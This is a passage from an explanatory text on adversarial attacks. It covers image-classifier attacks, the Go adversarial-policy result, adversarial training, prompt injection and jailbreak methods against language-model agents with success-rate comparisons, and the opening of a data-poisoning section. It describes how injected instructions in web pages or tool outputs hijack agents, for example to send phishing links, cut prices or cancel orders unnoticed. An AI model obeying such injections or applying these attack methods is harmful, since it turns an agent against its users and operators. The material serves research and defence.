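A company that offers a classifier over the internet does not reveal the model's gradients, but an attacker who receives its confidence scores can estimate them. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly and queries the model, lowers it and queries again, then divides the difference in loss by the difference in the pixel value. Doing this for all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour photograph takes 301,056 queries for a single gradient. Practical *query attacks* use fewer queries by testing changes to many pixels at once, or by keeping a population of altered pictures and creating new ones from the best.

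If the model returns only a label, the attacker has no gradient to follow, but can start from a picture that the model already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original, undoing any step that restores the right answer. Getting closer to the original takes more queries.

*Transfer* attacks need almost no queries, because the attacker computes the changes on a substitute model. Their success depends heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues tested this on a network that they had trained to resist attacks. They used seven-step PGD as the attack and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the data.

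| Where the attacker computed the changes | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| Substitute with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Separate copy with the same resistant training | 64.2% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |

An attacker who had guessed the wrong training method would have thought the target model almost unbreakable. Keeping the parameters secret gives some protection here, but much of it disappears if the attacker can copy the defender's training method.

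### A stop sign and a Go program

All these attacks feed the altered numbers directly to the model. A sticker on a real object reaches the model through a camera, at an unknown distance and angle and in unknown lighting. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed an attack for these conditions in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their search minimised the average loss for a chosen wrong label over many photographs of a sign, taken from different positions, and artificially varied copies. It confined the changes to patches that looked like stickers and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

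Researchers put printed black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 100% of the photographs from the stationary tests and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car. Adversarial examples can therefore still work when photographed, if the attacker designs them for that. However, the test covered only a road sign classifier. A self-driving car also has to find the sign in the scene, and may combine evidence from many frames and from a map.

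In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They trained a second program to beat it by playing against a copy whose parameters stayed fixed. When choosing a move, the attacking program could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it had no access to the gradients. It could play any legal move, so the rules of Go replaced the perturbation budget.

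The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it was not a good Go player in general. It won by steering the game towards positions in which KataGo built a ring-shaped group of stones and failed to detect, until too late, that the group was about to be captured. Human experts learned this strategy and used it unaided to beat superhuman programs. A follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three defences, including repeated training against such attackers, and newly trained attackers beat each of them.

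The Go result is harder to dismiss than the image results because the attack required no unnatural changes. The attacker played only legal moves, and KataGo lost under the ordinary rules. Millions of games of self-play had made KataGo superhuman in the positions that strong players reach, but in positions they rarely reach, it still made a mistake that a person can learn to exploit.

### Why do small changes work?

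Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they arise because developers build neural networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Many tiny changes to the input can then add up, as they did in the example with 1,000 inputs. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the average size of a weight is m, the score can change by ε·m·n. This total grows with n even though no single change becomes more visible.

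Simple linear models are vulnerable to attack: one that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong on adversarial inputs. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples are caused by the strong nonlinearity of very deep networks. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against explaining them by linearity in deep networks. Many common networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. A picture and its adversarial version were in different regions, though the linear explanation predicts that they would share one, and the path between them crossed region boundaries more often than paths in random directions.

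Carlini and Wagner, however, had found that the score of the target class rose almost linearly along the straight line from an original picture to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be true, since a path with many slight bends may still be nearly straight overall. Strict linearity looks refuted, but rough linearity remains a plausible explanation of how small changes add up. Rough linearity does not explain why the network gives weight to patterns that people cannot see.

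Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that those patterns are useful. Consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature φ(x) be any number computed from the picture. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y·φ(x)] > 0

It is *robust* if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

E[min y·φ(x + δ)] > 0, with the minimum over all allowed δ

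Pointed ears might be a robust feature of cats. A faint texture could be just as predictive in the data, but an attacker can reverse it with an invisible change to the image. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the ears over the texture.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes are meaningless noise. For each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set, they chose another class at random, changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. If the changes were noise, the network should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on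 the normal data.

A stricter version gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. This made visible features misleading, because a network that learned from them would call real dogs cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. It can only have learned this from the invisible changes, so they must carry information that also holds for ordinary pictures.

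The experiment also suggests that attacks transfer between models because models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The more a design learned from these pictures, the more often attacks on the original network fooled it too.

This is strong evidence that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, but it does not cover all of them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without useful features. A new network trained on these examples learned nothing from them, and they did not transfer to other networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

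A more recent account starts from everything a network accepts as a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a class's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate in how many independent directions the samples vary, using the formula

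(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and D if it is equal in every direction.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the set of images classified as cats had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class had about 10. Nearly all the images sampled from the network's set looked like static to a person. A set that spreads in almost every direction comes close to almost every point, so any picture of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension increased from low to full.

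Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and found this across 18 networks. The most robust network's sets still had about 250 dimensions. A few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced samples that a person could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

The size of the gap calls for caution for two reasons. First, each sample begins as random noise, and a slight change is enough to make a fragile network accept it, so the samples stay almost as varied as the noise. High dimension and short distance are therefore partly two measurements of the same thing. Second, the comparison is uneven because it compares everything the network accepts only with real photographs, though people would also recognise cats in drawings and noisy photographs. Separately, a correlation across networks cannot show whether shrinking the set makes a network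 robust or whether training for robustness shrinks the set.

The three accounts are largely compatible. Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, fragile features explain why models share weaknesses, and the geometric account describes how much of the input space a network gets wrong. Ilyas and colleagues have the best experimental evidence because they changed the training data and observed the effect. Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features alone do not explain why robust training compresses the entire set of accepted inputs, and say the field has reached no consensus.

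### Training on attacks

The most widely used defence applies the attack during training. Adversarial training looks for parameters w that do well on the worst version of each example:

min over w of E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y) ], with the maximum over all δ within the budget ε

In practice, training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the developer's problem, the outer minimum. The developer attacks a batch of examples using the current parameters, takes an ordinary training step on the altered examples, and then attacks the next batch using the new parameters. With seven PGD steps per batch, this takes about eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

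Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on normal digits and digits altered by their one-step attack, giving the two equal weight. The network's error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and it became slightly more accurate on normal digits. But attacks transferred from the ordinary network caused more errors (19.6%) than attacks computed directly on the new one. This was a sign that the new network's gradients had become less useful to an attacker, which researchers call gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget had no resistance to PGD, because they had learned to recognise only the narrow set of changes that the one-step attack produces.

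Training against PGD worked better. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 out of 255, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues list an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on normal pictures and 0% under attack. The gain depended on the network's size. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every picture, although they could learn the task from normal examples.

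Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. The theory of fragile features predicts such a loss, because this training stops the network from using information that is valid but easy to reverse. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial task on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the trade-off does not apply to every task.

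In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard suite of white-box and black-box attacks. Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same design would have been without adversarial training, so Bunzel looked up or approximated that figure.

| Benchmark and budget | Models | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against the same or a similar design |
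|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The accuracy losses are approximate. For about half the models, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Many of the best robust models also train on extra synthetic images that the ordinary versions did not have, so robustness may reduce accuracy by more than these estimates.

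### How robust are the best classifiers?

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of normal pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack, at the same budget of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used. It dates from 2024, and the comparison includes no newer CIFAR-10 models. Another paper from 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, ranks a different network of the same design first, so the exact record is uncertain. Robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017, even though AutoAttack is the tougher test. An attacker can still make the best of these models fail on a quarter of the pictures with changes that people hardly notice.

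Swin-L is among the best networks on ImageNet, with an accuracy of 79.7% on normal pictures and 62.3% under AutoAttack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* and confirmed them on a sample of 1,000 pictures. The attack budget was 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10, so the scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

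Reznik and colleagues then asked whether robust classifiers also classify images as people do. They took four, including Swin-L, and searched for images that two of them would confidently put in different classes. To keep the images recognisable, they searched among the outputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. The search used only the classifiers' outputs, so gradient masking could not stop it from finding disagreements. It tested 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a share of the 1,008 resulting images.

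On the images made with a given classifier, its answers matched people's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched 85% or more. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because each image was designed to make two classifiers disagree, so whenever one matched a person's answer the other did not. But a classifier with human-like judgement would have done clearly better than the others, and none of the four did.

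Seventeen other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Agreement would be higher on everyday photographs, because the search picked images on which robust models disagreed. Still, these classifiers drew on years of robustness research, and a search beyond the small changes they had trained on quickly found images that many of them classified differently from most people.

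## Attacks on the inputs of language models and agents

An attacker can alter an image by following the gradient in small steps, because slightly darkening a pixel produces another valid image. Attackers can't change text this gradually, because a language model's input is made up of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them.

### Why text is harder to search than pixels

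Adversarial texts are harder to find than adversarial images because the gradient is a much poorer guide for text. The number of possible texts alone does not explain the difficulty. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, different texts of 20 tokens, but even a small greyscale picture has far more altered versions.

A language model does have gradients. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the attacker can calculate the gradient g of the loss with respect to those numbers. Replacing a token with embedding e₁ by a token with embedding e₂ changes the loss by roughly

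(e₂ − e₁) · g

This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The attacker therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, then tests them on the model.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced a jailbreak attack called greedy coordinate gradient. It appends a suffix of 20 tokens to a request and changes one token at a time. At every step it shortlists 256 replacements for each position, draws 512 of the 5,120 possible swaps at random, runs the model on all 512 and keeps the best. Over 500 steps, it queries the model 256,000 times to produce one suffix. By comparison, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used to test their image classifiers took 20 steps and computed one gradient at each.

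Text attacks also lack a natural perturbation budget. The attacker can usually write anything that fits in the input, so the most important limit is the number of attempts.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nearly every attack on a language model repeats the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores them by running the target model, selects the best, and updates whatever produced them. There are four common ways to implement this loop.

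| Form | Source of proposals | Score | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | token swaps that the gradient favours | the target's loss | the text |
| Search | an attacker model with fixed parameters | a second model's rating | the pool of texts and the feedback on them |
| Reinforcement learning | an attacker model in training | usually success or failure | the attacker model's parameters |
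| People | human testers | their own reading of the result | what the testers know |

Gradient attacks need white-box access and are poorly suited to agents. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that an agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, and no gradient passes through a tool call. They therefore tested agents with two search attacks. The first, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses a language model to rewrite an attack in several ways, then drops the weak branches and expands the strong ones, for up to 250 attempts per task. The second is a genetic search that runs for 31 generations of eight candidates each.

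Both searches need a way to compare failed attacks, because the agent either carries out the attacker's instruction or doesn't. A second model, the judge, reads what the agent did and rates how close each failure came to success. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes tests that handle the same problem under different assumptions about access. The attacks in these tests search in ordinary language, and one is for an attacker who can see the target's text but not its probability scores.

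Reinforcement learning moves the effort from the single attack to the attacker. For each malicious task, a common method has the attacker model write a group of candidates, and gives each a reward r of 1 if it worked and 0 if it did not. The method then compares every candidate with its group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes candidates with a positive A more likely and the rest less likely. If one of six attacks works, its A is about 2.24 and each failure's is about −0.45. If none works, all six rewards are equal and the attacker model learns nothing. A robust target can therefore stall training at the start. Climbing the Hill, a recent tool, avoids this by training against a series of increasingly robust targets.

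OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a different solution, in which OpenAI trained an attacker model and a varied set of defender models at the same time. The attacker was rewarded for causing a failure, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and still completing the original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards. OpenAI says the training used as much computing power as some of its largest runs for refining models after pretraining.

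Human attackers are slower than automated ones but still useful. In a public competition, 464 participants submitted 272,000 attacks on agents built from 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. About 3% of the attacks (8,648) succeeded. In a copy of such a competition, OpenAI's attacker model broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers broke it in 13%. OpenAI does not say how many attempts either side had, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

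OpenAI also tested its attacker model on a vending machine in its office that is run by an AI agent. The attacker practised on a simulated copy, then used what it had found against the live agent. It achieved all three goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This is better evidence than a benchmark score that the attacks also work on real systems, though it covers only one system.

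### Why refusing does not stop a prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The developer wants the model to refuse the user's request, so a refusal stops the attack.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user attacks the model by controlling part of what it reads, such as a web page, an email, a stored document or an agent's saved notes. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web article and send the summary to a colleague, but the page contains a hidden instruction to send the colleague a phishing link. If the agent stops as soon as it notices the instruction, it sends neither the link nor the summary, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent's work.

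He and colleagues therefore score two outcomes. Let a be 1 if the agent carries out the injected task and u be 1 if it completes the user's task. The defender wants

u · (1 − a) = 1

which is true only if the agent ignores the instruction and keeps using the page around it.

PromptGuard is a detector that discards any tool output it flags as suspicious. One experiment tested it with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by running a static attack on 420 pairs of user task and injected task from AgentDojo, a test bed of email, banking, travel and office chores. PromptGuard reduced the attack success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%. But the agent under attack completed the user's task in only 16.19% of cases, about half as often as with no defence (31.90%).

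### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, an attacker who makes k = 100 attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of succeeding at least once, or about 63%.

Real attack attempts are not independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which 4.7% of strong prompt injections got past Claude Opus 4.5 on the first attempt.

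| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

This is partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If nine out of ten tasks are immune and each attempt on the tenth has a 10% chance of success, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%, as before. But 100 attempts on each task will break only about 10% of the tasks, rather than the 63% expected if every task had a 1% chance per attempt. Some injected tasks also fail because the agent can't do them even when the user asks directly.

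Attempts also resemble one another. An attacker who rewords an idea that has just failed will probably fail again, and one who resubmits the same text to an agent with no randomness in its output will get the same result. By contrast, an attacker who learns from failures can make later attempts better than early ones. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about small percentages than as a way of predicting results. Finding the success rate over a hundred attempts requires running them, because it cannot be calculated from the single-attempt rate.

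The number of attempts a real attacker gets depends on the situation. Each failed attempt could get the attacker caught, but an attacker who plants one text on a popular web page may get an attempt at every agent that reads it.

In a conversation, a user whose request is refused can reply and try to persuade the model to comply. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco, compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns and found that leading closed models ranked differently under the two. A buyer who compares models only on single-message attacks could therefore pick the wrong one for a chatbot.

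### When more successful attacks train a weaker model

Developers who attack their own models, a practice called red-teaming, usually train the model on the attacks that worked. This is adversarial training with hidden instructions instead of altered pixels. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether an attack tool that breaks more tasks also supplies better training data.

He et al. ran two published attack tools that use reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each tool's attacks. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training: one static attack, TAP and a genetic search.

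The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most effective of the three attacks hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model learns to imitate what it did on the same task without an attack. They also tried attacks from their own tool, PIPETTE. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most effective attack hijacked.

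| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker model in three of the four set-ups. But two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, and four coin tosses come up heads at least three times in 31% of cases. Even the gap of eight tasks is not decisive, because two equally robust models would differ by that much about one time in ten, according to a standard test that ignores that both faced the same tasks. The results are good evidence that a higher success rate in red-teaming does not guarantee a more robust model, but only weak evidence that it makes the model worse.

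The 40 tasks are also unusually hard to defend. He and colleagues picked them because static attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Each iterative attack needs around 250 runs of the agent per task, so they limited those runs to tasks where the agent was known to be vulnerable. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often attacks would succeed on tasks in general.

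He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to *mode collapse*. The attacker model gets the same reward for a successful attack whether the trick is new or reused. Once it has a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, the easiest way to get more reward is to repeat it on other tasks. The defender then trains on thousands of versions of the same few tricks and can remain vulnerable to others.

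Both tools discourage repetition, but only in wording. PISmith rewards less predictable tokens, though it cuts this bonus sharply once attacks succeed often. RL-Hammer rewards attacks that share few phrases or have embeddings that are far apart. Its developers reported that their attacker model earned this reward by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had already found that earlier methods made attacks either varied or effective, but rarely both. Its method split the task into two steps, with a model drawing up a varied list of goals before any attack began.

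### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE tries to measure the trick behind the words. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out names, account numbers and other details of the task. A second model turns the descriptions into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix X. PIPETTE then looks for a small dictionary D of 32 basic strategies, and a table Γ of how much of each strategy every attack uses, by minimising

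½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term is large if the dictionary describes the attacks badly. The second is large if the descriptions draw on many strategies, so minimizing it favors describing each attack as a mixture of only a few.

When the attacker model succeeds again, PIPETTE finds the strategies in the dictionary closest to the new attack, and another language model grades from 1 to 5 how fully they explain it. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the grade becomes the explainability score, ES. The extra reward is

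s · (1 − ES)

where s is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A reworded old trick has an ES near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. A working attack that the dictionary explains only halfway earns 0.5. Because failures earn nothing, the attacker model can't collect the bonus by writing nonsense.

A fixed dictionary would let the attacker model find one new trick and repeat it forever. PIPETTE therefore rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. It adds the attacks that the old version explained poorly and keeps the earlier ones, so a trick loses its bonus soon after the attacker finds it and doesn't regain it later.

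He and colleagues checked for mode collapse by scoring how well each tool's collection explained a set of attacks that none of the tools had produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rebuilds, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results fit the mode-collapse explanation, but the test is not fully independent because PIPETTE trained its attacker model using the same kind of score. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared the grades with human judgement.

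PIPETTE also broke more practice tasks than either rival (70.54% on Qwen3-4B) and gathered the most attacks (8,299). So a high success rate in red-teaming can accompany a robust model. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from variety, because PIPETTE's collection also differed in size and in how the tool sampled tasks.

The other half of PIPETTE trains the defender. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives zero reward both to an agent that obeys an injection and to one that ignores it but stops early. The reward also doesn't show which of the agent's words led to the failure. Training with such rewards made the agents less useful. Llama-8B completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks before training on PIPETTE's attacks, 35.05% afterwards, and 29.90% after training by imitation.

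PIPETTE's defender first learns to make two checks before each action: whether the latest tool output contains an instruction, and whether the planned action serves something the user asked for. PIPETTE then rewards individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is, and can ask how likely the model would be to write a token y under two opposite orders:

log [ P(y | told to ignore the injection) / P(y | told to obey it) ]

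The method gives a positive score to tokens the model is more likely to write when told to ignore the injection, and a negative score to tokens associated with obeying it. Qwen3-4B trained this way completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before any training, and Llama-8B completed 41.24%.

The complete system resisted iterative attacks well. The table again shows the share of the 40 hard tasks that each attack hijacked, with around 250 attempts per task.

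| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | none | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | none | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | its built-in training | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also work by training. They and PIPETTE all have average attack success rates below 1% on static attacks, and differences between them appear only when the attacker can try again.

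Each percentage is based on 40 tasks, so a single task changes it by 2.5 points, and a true rate of 7% would still produce a score of zero about one time in eighteen. The attacks were iterative but only weakly adaptive, because they came from a language model with only four billion parameters whose instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. In a 2025 test of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections, stronger adaptive attacks broke most of them. He and colleagues also ran only one round of attack and training, and did not train a new attacker against the finished models, the step that defeated the defended Go programs.

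### Counting techniques

PIPETTE's dictionary depends on which attacks one tool found, so two teams can't compare their dictionaries directly. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead uses a fixed taxonomy, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, for example by faking its source, disguising it or applying social pressure. The taxonomy has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A tool's *coverage* is the share of techniques for which it has produced at least one working attack.

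As with worst-case testing, the reason to measure coverage is that a test omitting the technique an agent handles worst makes the agent look more robust than it is. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's own tests, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general iterative attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to a single technique. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently didn't use it enough.

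Damianakis and Psounis's tool, AutoPI, uses a language model to write one injection for each sub-technique on a list. A judge explains why any injections failed, and the model then writes up to three new versions of each failed injection, keeping the same technique. AutoPI needs no training and uses only the agent's visible behaviour. They compared it with two trained tools on up to 949 AgentDojo tasks, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

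| Tool | Tasks broken, for about the same computing cost or less | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 |

The technique counts for Climbing the Hill and PIMiner come from longer runs, which favour them. The tool that broke the most tasks relied on very few ideas, and more than 99% of its successful attacks claimed some kind of authority. AutoPI shows the same trade-off, breaking more tasks but with fewer techniques when it used its attempts to refine one good attack.

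AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it writes its attacks from the same list of techniques that Damianakis and Psounis use to count them. They reduced this advantage by having a language model label every tool's attacks without being told which tool wrote them, and by comparing equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. They also measured the distance between the attacks' embeddings, which requires no list. On the full set of tasks, PIMiner matched AutoPI on one version of this measure and beat it on another. AutoPI led only after they removed the tasks that a standard ready-made attack could break. AutoPI plausibly finds more varied attacks, but the size of its lead depends on the measure.

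Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so they can't say whether broader coverage leads to a more robust model. He et al. did train defenders, but changed other things along with the variety of attacks. Settling the question would require attack collections of equal size that differ only in the number of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite some further evidence from practice, reporting that Anthropic trained early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool outputs, and that this left them more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that the user had pasted in.

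### Current success rates

Attack success rates for leading models vary widely, mostly because the tests differ. The table shows results for prompt injection, with the number of attempts where the developer or tester has published it.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
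| the same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| the same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, using tools | 150 | 40% of scenarios | Damianakis and Psounis, from Google DeepMind |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, AgentDojo | up to 529 | 6.2% of tasks | Damianakis and Psounis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's attacker model | rate per attempt | 0.05% of attempts | OpenAI |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. The model resisted every attack while writing code, but when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, most attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded. A company that read only the coding result would badly misjudge the risk of letting the model use a web browser.

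Attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 also differed between two tests. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, the lowest rate of the 13 models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5%. Strong attacks selected by Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The competition counted every submission, including clumsy ones, and required the attack to stay hidden from the user.

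Haiku 5.5's low attack success rate also needs careful interpretation. Attacks succeeded on six of 97 tasks, four of them at the first attempt with a standard ready-made attack. Hundreds of further attempts by AutoPI added only two more. The model may be robust, or the mid-sized open model that wrote the attacks may not have been good enough at it. Damianakis and Psounis left out the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per task with four tools would have cost too much.

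GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI trained the model on injections from the same attacker model that it used in the test, though the test scenarios were new. The result shows that the training worked against this attacker, but a different one might do better. The model may also be more vulnerable to some types of injection than the average suggests. An early version of the attacker model found a class of injections that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI gives their success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol only as below 10%. Even at a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

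## Poisoning the training data

Poisoning changes the examples that a developer trains on so that training produces a worse model, whereas altering inputs leaves the model unchanged. Poisoning may therefore affect everyone who uses the model, including people who never see anything the attacker wrote.

### A search inside a search

Write D for the developer's data and D′ for the attacker's additions. The developer trains on both, which gives the parameters

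w*(D′) = the w that minimises L(D ∪ D′, w)

The attacker looks for the additions that make this trained model as bad as possible:

max over D′ of A(w*(D′))

A is the loss the attacker cares about, such as the average loss on ordinary examples or the loss on one particular picture. The threat model limits D′, for instance to 1% of the training set. This is a two-level problem because A depends on the w that the developer's own search finds.

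A simple classifier shows how poisoning works. It sorts measurements into two classes by computing the mean of each class and placing a threshold midway between them. Each class has 100 training points, and the means are 0 and 10, so the threshold is 5. The attacker adds ten points at 50 and labels them as the first class. That class's mean rises to 500/110 ≈ 4.55, and the threshold moves to 7.27. If the values in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the attack raises the error rate on the second class from 0.6% to 8.6%.

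Training this classifier takes one line of arithmetic, so the attacker can solve the outer problem by hand. Adding k points at position z puts the threshold at

5 + kz / (2(100 + k))

The damage grows with z, and a single point at 500 does slightly more harm than the ten points at 50.

Neural networks have no such formula. To test an altered input against a fixed model, an attacker runs the model once, but to test a candidate D′ exactly, the attacker has to train a model. Following the gradient is also harder, because by the chain rule

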